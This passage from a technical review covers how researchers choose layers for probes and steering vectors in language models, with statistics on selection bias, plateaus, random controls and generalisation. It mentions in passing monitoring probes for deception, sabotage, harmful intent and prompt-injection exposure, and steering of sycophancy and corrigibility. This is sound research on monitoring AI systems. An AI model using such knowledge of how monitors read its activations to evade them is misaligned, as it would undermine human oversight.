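At a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.026 instead of 0.083. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) makes the same point about medical statistics, where analyses of the same data have correlated errors, so the most extreme result is less extreme than it would be if the errors were independent.

Measured differences are mostly small. Acharya and colleagues compared the highest accuracy over 12 layers with the accuracy at a layer chosen on other data, using 16 models and about 800 examples per task. The difference averaged 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. These values are smaller than in the worked example mostly because the dataset is larger. The formula gives about 0.023 for 12 independent, equally good layers with an accuracy of 0.80 on 800 examples, so correlation between layers may have reduced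 the difference only slightly.

Acharya and colleagues' figure may also be slightly too low. They divided the data into three parts and chose the layer for each test part by its scores on the other two, but the probes that produced those scores had trained partly on the test part. They acknowledge this and did not run a fully nested version. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an inflation of at most 0.010 from a nested check on hallucination probes.

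For steering, Raj compared 109 combinations of layer and strength on the data used to choose them and on the final test data. The average shift towards the intended behaviour was 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the test data. For individual combinations, the shift differed between the two datasets by 0.019 on average, in either direction.

Selection can matter much more on other kinds of data. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed models of brain recordings and defined a selection penalty,

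$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}},$$

where $M_s^{\text{test}}$ is the test score at layer $s$ and $\hat{s}$ is the layer with the best validation score. The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, choosing on the test data reversed the answer to whether an inner layer beat the output layer. The penalty is not pure luck, because validation data sometimes lead to a layer that really is worse. These models don't process text, so the formula is more useful here than the numbers.

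Picking the best layer also raises the score expected by chance. Brzezinka shuffled the labels on 84 names, half famous and half invented, 1,000 times and picked the best layer again each time. The best probe still averaged an AUROC of about 0.65, and in one shuffle out of 20 it passed 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. This is partly because the scoring counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6. The real probes scored at least 0.99, well above chance, but a best-layer AUROC of 0.70 on a dataset this small would be very weak evidence of a signal.

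### Plateaus

Often no single layer is clearly best. Di Cicco's probes had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878 at all eight layers probed. Layer 30 had the highest AUROC most often, but in only 16 of the 50 repeats. These results don't show that the model represents code correctness at layer 30 in particular.

A fairer report names every layer within one standard error of the best. This adapts the one-standard-error rule from statistics, which *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) traces to Breiman and colleagues. The original rule selects the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. The choice of one standard error is only a convention. Sadeghi and Becker use the same threshold to define a plateau of equally good directions, and it works just as well for layers.

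The standard error should be for the difference in accuracy between two layers, because both are tested on the same examples. Suppose layer 14 gets 80 of 100 examples right and layer 18 gets 77. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the gap of 0.03. But if the two probes disagree on only five examples, and layer 14 is right on four of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.022, and layer 18 falls outside the plateau. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics paper, uses a version of the rule that accounts for shared data and reports that the original version chose models that were much too simple.

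A researcher can estimate this by bootstrap, drawing test examples at random with replacement and rescoring all layers on each draw. Related examples must again be drawn together. Sadeghi and Becker warn that some of their intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats about seven answers to each question as independent.

Layers have no natural order of simplicity, so the researcher needs another criterion for choosing among those on the plateau. For a probe, an earlier layer is often sensible because monitoring software can read it before the model finishes its forward pass. For steering, the layer with the fewest side effects is a better choice. A layer in the middle of the plateau is safer if the plateau may shift on new data. A researcher may also prefer the layer used in earlier work, to keep results comparable. Any of these criteria is legitimate if the researcher chooses it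 before seeing the test scores.

Bajwa and Poesio take the earliest layer with the highest score, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) also breaks exact ties in favour of the earlier layer. But exact ties are rare unless scores are close to 1, so this rule doesn't apply to most plateaus, where the scores are close but not equal.

When results plateau across several layers, you can also check a conclusion by repeating the analysis at the other layers in the plateau. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), replacing the chosen layer with either of the next two best would change each comparison between model families by at most 0.01.

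### Comparing rival methods

Comparing two methods at a single layer can be unfair, because each may work best at a different depth. Brzezinka, for example, clips extreme values before computing a measure of neuron activity. At layer 22 of the smallest model, the usual clipping level gave an AUROC of 0.944, while a stricter level gave 0.509, about chance. The stricter level reached 0.910 at its own best layer, so a comparison at layer 22 alone would have hidden that it was only slightly worse.

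Each method in a comparison should use its own best layer, chosen from the same candidates using the same validation data. A new method tuned over 32 layers has an unfair advantage over a baseline fixed at the last layer. But if the claim is about one particular layer, both methods have to use that layer. Acharya and colleagues use the best layer for each type of prompt, and note that their results compare the best accuracy each type can reach, not the accuracy at any one layer.

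*The Reference Matters* (2026) compares two probes that read a network's weights instead of its activations. It reports how often each probe wins across the central 70% of layers, along with each one's median and lowest accuracy. This helps anyone who can't run a sweep, because it shows how each probe performs when the layer is poorly chosen. Researchers need to set the range of layers in advance, since leaving some out can change which probe wins.

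### Random directions of equal size

Some layers may be more sensitive than others to any added vector, so a steering curve could peak at one of them even if the steering vector had nothing to do with the concept. The necessary control is a random vector of the same size, added at the same layer and to the same tokens.

At each of the 109 combinations, Raj tested 20 random directions of the same length as the steering vector. The random directions had an average effect close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the steering vectors. At 105 of the 109 combinations, the steering vector beat at least 97.5% of the random directions.

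Raj also built vectors from the same examples after randomly swapping the two members of some pairs. These were harder to beat, and the real vector met the same criterion at only 79 of the 109. This may be because random swaps rarely cancel the real vector's direction completely, so the shuffled vector may still point partly along or against it. *SteerCheck* (2026) sets out to measure how much of the original direction shuffled vectors keep.

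The minimum control is a random direction of the same length as the learned one. It may disturb the model less than the learned direction does, so a stricter control matches the side effects instead. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know". Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the learned direction raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random direction with the same side effects raised them by 7, 9 and 1.

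One random direction may be unusual, so researchers should average over several. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five and, for each example, subtracts their effects from that of the real vector. Its main averages varied little across the random directions.

Raj ran these controls only after choosing the layer, so they show that the vector matters at that layer but not why the curve peaks there. To find out why, a researcher would have to steer with random directions at every candidate layer and subtract their curve from the real one. The equivalent control for a weight edit is a random change of equal size to the same matrix. For a probe, it is to shuffle the labels and choose the layer again after each shuffle.

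### Publishing the whole curve

A reader given only the best-scoring layer and its score can't tell whether the peak is broad, at the edge of the range of layers tested, or a single high score between two poor layers. An isolated high score like that is often noise.

A curve can also have two peaks. When Acharya and colleagues asked models for a word's last letter, probe accuracy rose at about 10% of the models' depth, by a similar amount in models of every size, and rose again in the second half, much more in larger models. The best layer could therefore be among the first few in a small model and near the end in a large one. A table of best layers would make these two signals look like one that moves later as models grow.

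Publishing the full sweep takes almost no extra work, because the numbers already exist. Raj shows the results for every layer, behaviour and model as a heatmap. Test scores for the layers that weren't chosen are also worth including, as Di Cicco does, with a note that they weren't used to choose the layer.

### Reporting checklist

To make a layer choice repeatable, a paper should state:

- the exact model, its number of layers, whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, and where in the block the method acts;
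- the tokens it reads or changes, and the metric;
- the size of each of the three data sets, and what kept related examples together;
- every layer tried and, for steering, every strength and how it was scaled;
- the rule for choosing the layer, including ties, and when the choice became final;
- the chosen layer's score on the selection data and on the test data, with standard errors, and the other layers on the plateau;
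- the best layer of each rival method, and the layers tried for it;
- the number of random controls, how their size was matched, and the layers where they ran;
- the full curve, as numbers.

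## Choosing a layer for a probe

Setting up a probe means choosing the layer, the tokens to read, the component of the block to read from, and whether to use one layer or several. Once the clearly bad layers are ruled out, the choice of tokens or component often matters more than the choice of layer, although the layer gets most of the attention.

### How much the layer is worth

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports results for probes that separate factual from hallucinated answers in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets. The average AUROC was 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer, and 0.952 at the best layer for each model and dataset. Moving from the last layer to the middle gained about twice as much as moving from the middle to the best, and using the middle layer requires no search over layers. The best layer was 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral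 and 18 in Qwen2.5.

The remaining 0.011 can still matter in practice. In the same experiments, a gain of 0.013 over the middle layer cut false alarms by 15 to 20% at a threshold that caught 90% of hallucinations.

Larger models can have very long plateaus. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model that predicts which prompts will derail its response. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. It then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, so almost any layer in the second half would have worked.

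In some models, probes perform poorly at the middle layers. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. In three, the probes had AUROCs above 0.92 from the early layers onward. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, AUROCs fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20. For the instruction-tuned version, the layer chosen using validation data was 22, where the AUROC was 0.975. Another way of scoring the same activations stayed above 0.95 throughout, so the information was present in layers 2 to 20, but the probes failed to detect it.

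### Finding layers and tokens by "loudness"

A sweep over layers needs labels, and a sweep over tokens may need a label for every token. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither labels nor trained probes. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues tested it on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which moved an agent through small grid mazes and wrote out their reasoning before each move. To label a token for this test, they cut the text off there and forced the model to answer up, down, left or right. A probe then had to predict that answer from the token's activation, so guessing scores 0.25.

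The score builds on the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 as an improvement on the logit lens. The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it were already a final one, while the Jacobian lens first translates it. The translation uses a matrix $\bar{J}_\ell$ of derivatives, which records how much each coordinate at the final layer changes when a coordinate at layer $\ell$ changes slightly, averaged over many texts and tokens. For an activation $a_{\ell,p}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $p$,

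$$\text{JLens}_\ell(a_{\ell,p}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar{J}_\ell\, a_{\ell,p})\right),$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns an activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a probability for every token. If $\bar{J}_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

The researcher then lists the vocabulary $V_s$ that expresses the signal $s$. For direction in GPT-OSS-20B, the list had 446 tokens, including translations and arrows. Loudness is the logarithm of their total probability:

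$$\text{loudness}_s(\ell, p) = \log \sum_{v \in V_s} \text{JLens}_\ell(a_{\ell,p})_v.$$

If the lens gives "left" a probability of 0.2 and all the other direction words together 0.2, the loudness is $\log 0.4$, or about −0.9. If it gives all the direction words, including "left", a total of only 0.001, the loudness is about −6.9. The loudest layer is the one with the highest average loudness over all tokens and texts. Dimofte and colleagues then picked the loudest tokens in each text at that layer, 20 for GPT-OSS-20B and 60 for Qwen.

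The loudest layers for direction were 15 in GPT-OSS-20B and 27 in Qwen. To check them, Dimofte and colleagues trained probes at nearly every layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe scored 0.800 at layer 15 and 0.818 at the best layer, 17. It also scored 0.795 and 0.798 at layers 11 and 12, around the midpoint of this 24-layer model. In Qwen, layer 27 was the best layer for a small neural network (0.626, against 0.610 at layer 19), but a linear probe did equally well at layer 19, near the middle of the model's 40 layers. They conclude that, for this signal, loudness did not clearly improve on picking the middle layer. Layer 27 was also the loudest of only nine layers measured in Qwen.

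### Tokens matter more than neighbouring layers

Loudness was much more useful for choosing tokens. At every layer, probes did better on loud tokens than on random ones, by 0.12 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 0.25 in Qwen. Probe scores at layers 11 to 20 in GPT-OSS-20B differed by only 0.023. But a very bad layer lowers the score about as much as badly chosen tokens do. On the same loud tokens, the linear probe scored 0.693 at layer 6, 0.125 below its best.

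Accuracy still rose with loudness after Dimofte and colleagues removed all the direction words, such as "left", along with the two tokens on either side of each, so direction words alone don't explain why loud tokens were easier to read. Many of the loudest remaining tokens were coordinates and brackets, written while the model traced a path. The loudness of an unrelated signal, the contents of the grid, did not predict how well direction could be read.

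The gain is available only when you can choose which tokens to score. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on loud tokens scored 0.800 on loud tokens but 0.609 on random ones. A probe trained on random tokens scored 0.751 on loud tokens and 0.655 on random ones. A monitor that must score every token should therefore be trained on a broad sample, and loudness could be used to decide which of its scores to trust. The evidence covers one environment and one signal. The grid's contents were planned as a second signal, but linear probes for them were close to chance everywhere, so they could not be used to test the method.

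A monitor that reads a whole text must also combine many tokens into one classification. If 20 tokens out of 10,000 contain the harmful request, averaging gives them 0.2% of the weight. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that MultiMax, a different rule for combining tokens, classified long prompts more accurately than averaging. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 deception probes, far more than the layer did.

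### Which part of the block to read

Most probes read the residual stream as it leaves a block. Odonnat and colleagues compared this position with seven others in each block, using nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They trained logistic regression probes on activations averaged over the tokens of each text, for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The table averages their results over the nine models.

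| Where the probe reads | Accuracy | Gain over the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, final layer | 58.5% | – |
| Residual stream, 60% depth | 59.0% | 0.5 points |
| Second layer-norm output, 60% depth | 60.9% | 2.4 points |
| Best layer and component for each model | 61.4% | 2.9 points |

The second layer-norm output is the residual stream after the attention output has been added, rescaled as input to the feed-forward network. Switching the probe to this output gained almost four times as much as moving from the final layer to 60% depth. Probing the second layer-norm output at 60% depth recovered 86% of the best possible gain with no search, while searching every layer of the residual stream recovered only 39%. In the smallest Llama model, probing the residual stream at 60% depth did 1.1 points worse than probing it at the final layer, but probing the layer-norm output at 60%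 depth did 2.0 points better.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the fixed choice performs, because Odonnat and colleagues picked both the component and the depth after seeing results on the same benchmark. The 60% depth is the average of the best depths in these nine models. The best possible pair's score is likewise an upper bound, because finding that pair required the test scores.

Part of the gain may also come from the rescaling. When a probe averages raw activations over tokens, the tokens with the longest vectors dominate the average, and normalisation removes most of that imbalance. A researcher who already saves the residual stream could normalise each token before averaging and measure how much of the 2.4 points this recovers.

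The best component to probe depends on the task. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on the outputs of attention or feed-forward networks beat residual-stream probes by 7 to 12% on a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates. In image models, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues found in *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) that activations inside the feed-forward network worked best when the new images were very unlike the training images, and the normalised attention output worked best when they were similar. It makes sense to try at least the layer-norm output as well as the residual stream before searching more finely over layers.

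### One layer or several

Using several layers avoids having to choose just one. The simplest way is to train a separate probe at each layer and average their predictions. LayerMix, the method in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, scores every layer by cross-validation and averages the predictions from the top five. Its average AUROC was 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.944 for an average over all layers. Using three or seven layers instead of five changed the result by at most 0.002.

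The 0.002 gain from averaging is tiny, but the single-layer figure comes from a layer picked with hindsight. A layer chosen without hindsight might do slightly worse, so averaging a few good layers is an easy precaution. The top five layers were usually close together, which explains why averaging helps so little and does no harm. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses more widely spaced layers to detect sabotage, with probes at six depths, fixed in advance, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. Each probe divides its activations by their typical size at that layer.

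Joining the activations of several layers into one long vector has worked less well:

- In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), joining three neighbouring layers lowered a linear probe's average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956.
- In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on all layers at once did about as well as one at 80% depth, and a small neural network did worse on all layers than on that one.

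A longer vector gives the probe more weights to fit from the same number of examples, and neighbouring layers mostly repeat each other.

Other probes learn how much each layer should count. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) blends the layers before classifying,

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(\theta),$$

and learns $\theta$ together with the classifier. Because the residual stream grows with depth, equal weights in this formula would still let the late layers dominate, so the learned weights are not a clean measure of which layers matter.

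Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained a probe to combine all tokens and all layers. On a benchmark of toxic prompts, with Llama-3.2-3B, fixed pooling had an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 73.5%. Learned weights raised it to 80.5% and a full attention mechanism to 84.5%, and the three methods ranked in the same order in two larger models. The attention version has 35 million trainable parameters, compared with about 3,000 for pooling. Tokens, layers and probe size all affected what the classifier could do, so the 11-point gain can't be credited to using several layers alone.

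Results for the most elaborate designs conflict. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh et al., 2025) feeds the activations of all layers to a small transformer and reports gains over single-layer probes, including on unfamiliar data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the same method scores 0.928, below a plain probe at the middle layer. But that comparison used ready-made pairs of right and wrong answers, while Suresh and colleagues designed their probe for text the model generates itself. With ready-made pairs, at least, a simple average of good layers is hard to outperform.

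### Readable information may go unused

High accuracy at a layer can come from the probe instead of the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the recipe, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabels the whole dataset accordingly, and trains the same kind of probe again. The model cannot have learned these labels, so any success is the probe memorising words. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

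$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. A probe with 92% and 60% has a selectivity of 32 points, so it is better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on this labelling task.

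A layer sweep should include the control at every layer, because individual words are easier to recover at some layers than at others. The control would catch false peaks like the one at layer 2 in Acharya and colleagues' letter probe, which appeared when the probe could memorise its words. Shuffling labels separately for each example is a weaker check because it leaves no consistent link between word and label for the probe to memorise.

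*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) criticises control tasks because the random task doesn't resemble language. In the random task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the property is missing.

For a property of a whole prompt, another model can serve as the control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* describes training the derailment probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses in question. That probe reached 0.72 because the prompts that derailed the large model were more ambiguous. The probe on the large model scored 14 points higher, and only that difference can reflect anything particular to the large model. Some of the difference may come from the large model representing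 the prompt in more detail.

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly, by removing a property from the activations and measuring what happened to the model's predictions. If a single direction $w$ of length 1 carries the property, the removal is

$$h \leftarrow h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

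If removing a property from a layer barely changes the model's predictions, the model wasn't relying on the property in that form. In BERT, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much the model's word predictions depended on it. The layer with the best probe is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses the property, unless someone has also intervened at that layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* includes one such test, at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, where pushing along the probe's direction made answers less truthful and removing that direction made them more truthful.

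A monitor works as long as the activation still predicts the label in deployment, whether or not the model uses that information.

### Choosing the layer on unfamiliar data

That link often breaks when the text changes, and it breaks sooner at some layers than at others. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers were, then tested them on data increasingly unlike the training set. Their score is 1 when the probe ranks answers as well as possible and 0 when it does no better than chance. These are averages for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B:

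| What the probe reads | Test data like the training data | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.52 | −0.05 |

On data like the training set, choosing between the last token and the average changes the probe's score by 0.01, and the choice of layer changes it by 0.06. On a new task, the differences grow to 0.16 for the token choice and 0.30 for the layer. Most layers of the Llama model scored about the same on data like the training set, but the early and final layers did much worse on new data. A sweep that uses only data like the training set could therefore pick one of these layers because it scored 0.01 higher, and the results wouldn't show how poorly it does on new data.

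The usual practice does not protect against this. Bajwa and Poesio choose their detection layer by cross-validation on the training data. This keeps the choice from biasing the evaluation, but it can't favour a layer that generalises better. It is safer to draw the training, selection and test sets from three different sources. With only two sources, the researcher can split the second between selection and testing.

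Choosing a better layer does not fix a probe whose direction no longer works on new data. In Stacey and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar data, the probability the model gave its own answer, which needs no training, beat every pure probe on short answers. Nearly all the methods were close to chance on long answers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports that a direction found on ready-made answers scored 0.477, no better than guessing, on answers the model wrote itself.

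If there is no unfamiliar data to test probes on, their tolerance to noise can serve as a rough substitute for comparing layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) adds random noise to the activations and records how much it takes to bring a trained probe's accuracy below 60%. This can separate layers with nearly equal accuracy. The noise has to be scaled to the size of the activations at each layer. In a 1-billion-parameter model, late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were about eight times as large. After rescaling, they tolerated about twice as much. Random noise isn't much like a new kind of text, so this test works best as a tie-breaker.

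### When a sweep is worth its cost

Computing time is rarely a reason to skip a sweep. With 5,000 examples, scoring every layer for LayerMix took about 30 seconds on one GPU. Fitting a Jacobian lens to avoid the sweep can take far longer. Dimofte and colleagues estimate that their experiments took roughly 90 GPU-hours, most of which went to fitting the lenses. A lens saves work only if someone has already fitted one or if every label is expensive.

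The main limit on a layer sweep is the number of labeled examples. In the earlier example, where two probes disagreed on five of 100 examples, the difference between their accuracies had a standard error of about 0.022. With 2,000 examples and the same rate of disagreement, it would be 0.005. A hundred examples are too few to detect a gain of 0.01, but enough to detect a valley as deep as the one in Qwen2.5.

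With about 2,000 labelled examples or more, it makes sense to sweep every layer and average the best few. With a few hundred, a reasonable approach is to try every fourth layer to rule out a dip in accuracy, then use the middle layer unless another is clearly better. If the probe will be used on new kinds of text, labels from a second source help more than a finer sweep on the first. A claim that a model does not represent something at all needs the full sweep, however much work it takes, because a probe's failure at one layer is little evidence that probes would fail at the others.

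## Choosing a layer for a steering vector by testing

A steering test has two settings, the layer and the strength, and a poor choice of one can make a good choice of the other look bad. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that a test at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when another layer would have worked. For example, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, always at layer 15. Steering averaged 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits, slightly better than a prompt, but only 51.4 for imitating public figures, where a prompt scored 89.1. They conclude that steering struggles to supply knowledge that isn't already active in the context. They may be right, but they tested only one layer, and imitation may need a different one.

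### Relative strength

Relative strength corrects for the growth of the residual stream by dividing the length of the added vector by the stream's average length at that layer, $r_\ell$:

$$\eta = \frac{|a|\,\|v\|}{r_\ell}.$$

Suppose a model's residual stream has an average length of 10 at layer 8, 32 at layer 18 and 100 at layer 28, and the steering vector has a length of 5 at all three. A coefficient of 1 then gives a relative strength of 0.5 at layer 8, 0.16 at layer 18 and 0.05 at layer 28. If steering in this model works best between 0.1 and 0.3, the text becomes incoherent at layer 8 and barely changes at layer 28. Layer 18 does best in this sweep because it suits a coefficient of 1, but all three layers might work equally well with suitable coefficients, which would be about 0.4 at layer 8 and 4 at layer 28.

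Real steering vectors often get longer with depth too, which partly offsets this. If the vector at layer 28 had a length of 30, a coefficient of 1 would give a relative strength of 0.3.

Researchers calculate the scale in slightly different ways. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push to each token's activation and tries relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) scales it to the layer's average activation. At layer 30 of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it steered replies towards acknowledging a message without offering feedback. The share of suitable replies rose from 0.65 to 0.82 at a relative strength of 0.5 and to 0.98 at 1.0, but a strength of 1.5 made the text incoherent.

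A steering vector with the same norm as the residual stream is very large, but this experiment steered only the last token. Relative strengths can be compared between layers only if the same tokens are steered at each layer.

### Contrastive activation addition

Most of the studies in this section use a method called contrastive activation addition, or CAA. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed it from an earlier method that subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another. They averaged over hundreds of pairs instead, to reduce noise. (Later work often cites the conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), which is the same paper under the first author's other surname.)

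Each pair is one multiple-choice question with two answers, "A" and "B", one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference between the activations at the answer letter, and the method adds it at every token position after the user's prompt.

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer of two Llama 2 chat models with coefficients of −1 and +1. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility. Steering had the largest effect at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

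This sweep used the same 50 questions per behaviour to choose the layer and to report the effect, so the results are somewhat optimistic. It also used the same coefficient at every layer, and other coefficients were tried only after the best layer had been picked. The paper acknowledges that this could have skewed the choice.

### Raj's protocol

In November 2026, Raj published a more careful version of this search, with separate test data and a limit on side effects. It works as follows:

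1. Build a CAA vector for each behaviour at every layer, then rescale the vectors at each layer to their average length.
2. Steer at every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1, and measure the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. Find the layer with the largest gap between the two.
3. Try eight non-zero coefficients, from −2 to 2, at each layer in a nine-layer window around it.
4. Choose the layer with the best combined effect in both directions.
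5. At that layer only, choose a coefficient for each direction. It must keep the loss on three capability benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
6. Freeze the layer and coefficient, and test them on new behaviour examples and new benchmark questions. A failure does not restart the search.

If $\Delta B(a, \ell)$ is the change in the behaviour's average probability, step 4 chooses

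$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \left[\max_{a>0} \Delta B(a,\ell) + \max_{a<0} \big(-\Delta B(a,\ell)\big)\right].$$

A layer that works fairly well in both directions can therefore beat a layer that works very well in only one. Someone who only wants to reduce sycophancy should choose the layer using the second term alone.

The scan in step 2 uses raw coefficients. Raj reports the relative strength of the final settings but does not equalise it across layers when choosing a layer. The window search only partly corrects this, because a layer that needs a coefficient of 3 is never tested at that value, and a layer outside the window is not tested again.

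### The best depth varies more by model than by behaviour

Raj applied the protocol to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and the same seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues used.

| Model | Layers in model | Layers chosen | Relative depth | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | 13 (5 of 7 behaviours) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 | 13 (4 of 7) |
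| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 | 13 (6 of 7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 | 18 (5 of 7) |

Raj numbers layers from 0 and calculates a layer's relative depth by dividing its number by that of the last layer. In the three 32-layer models, layer 13 did best in 15 of 21 cases. Layer 13 would have been a poor guess for Qwen2.5, where every chosen layer was at least four layers later.

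Other work also places Qwen2.5's best layers later than Llama-3.1's. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses the layers chosen in an earlier study of personality vectors, which searched every fourth layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, that study chose layer 20 for every trait except hallucination, for which it chose layer 16. In Llama-3.1-8B, it chose layer 16 for all traits. Given the four-layer spacing of the search, these choices are consistent with most of Raj's.

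There is much less evidence for larger models. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested steering at every layer of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, near layer 32 of 80 in the largest model. The best layers for adding and subtracting the vector were two apart in the 7-billion model, one apart in the 13-billion model and the same in the 70-billion model. They tested only refusal, on multiple-choice questions, and did not check whether steering damaged other abilities.

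Ali and colleagues also report that the peak effect shrinks as models grow. With $x$ as the number of parameters in billions, they fit

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

which gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. But a curve with three adjustable constants can fit almost any decline across three models. They also didn't match relative strength across models, so the larger ones may simply have received weaker pushes.

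*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar depth for Llama-3.3-70B, where steering at layer 33 (41% of the model's depth) produced better output than steering at layer 50. The paper acknowledges that choosing the layer after seeing favourable results could have introduced bias. It also studies how models recover from steering, so its best layer may not be the one where steering has the largest effect.

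### How many settings survived on new data

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases for each budget. Raj counted a setting as surviving if it still changed the behaviour on new examples and stayed within the budget on new benchmark questions.

| Capability budget | Cases with a non-zero setting | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
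| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The rates exclude cases where the search found no usable coefficient and left the model unsteered. Of all 56 cases, 16% produced a surviving setting at the 1-point budget, compared with 71% at 3 points.

Side effects caused nearly all the failures at 1 point, where 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour. Some of these failures may be due to the strictness of the test. Raj requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay within the budget. Suppose steering changes whether 8% of 1,500 answers are right, equally often in each direction, so that overall accuracy stays the same. The standard error is

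$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08}{1500}} \approx 0.0073,$$

and the interval reaches about 1.4 points below zero. This setting would fail a 1-point budget without doing any harm on average. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds.

Survival also depended on the model. At 3 points, 12 of 14 settings survived in Qwen2.5 but only 8 of 14 in Mistral.

### The cost of choosing the layer first

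Raj checked the capability benchmarks only after choosing the layer, so the search could pick a layer with a large effect and heavy side effects over a neighbouring layer that would have done better within the budget.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves, for a simplified model, that steering always makes predictions of ordinary text worse, and that for small coefficients the damage grows with the square of the coefficient. The paper also reports that in real language models, damage plotted against the coefficient forms the same U-shaped curve around zero.

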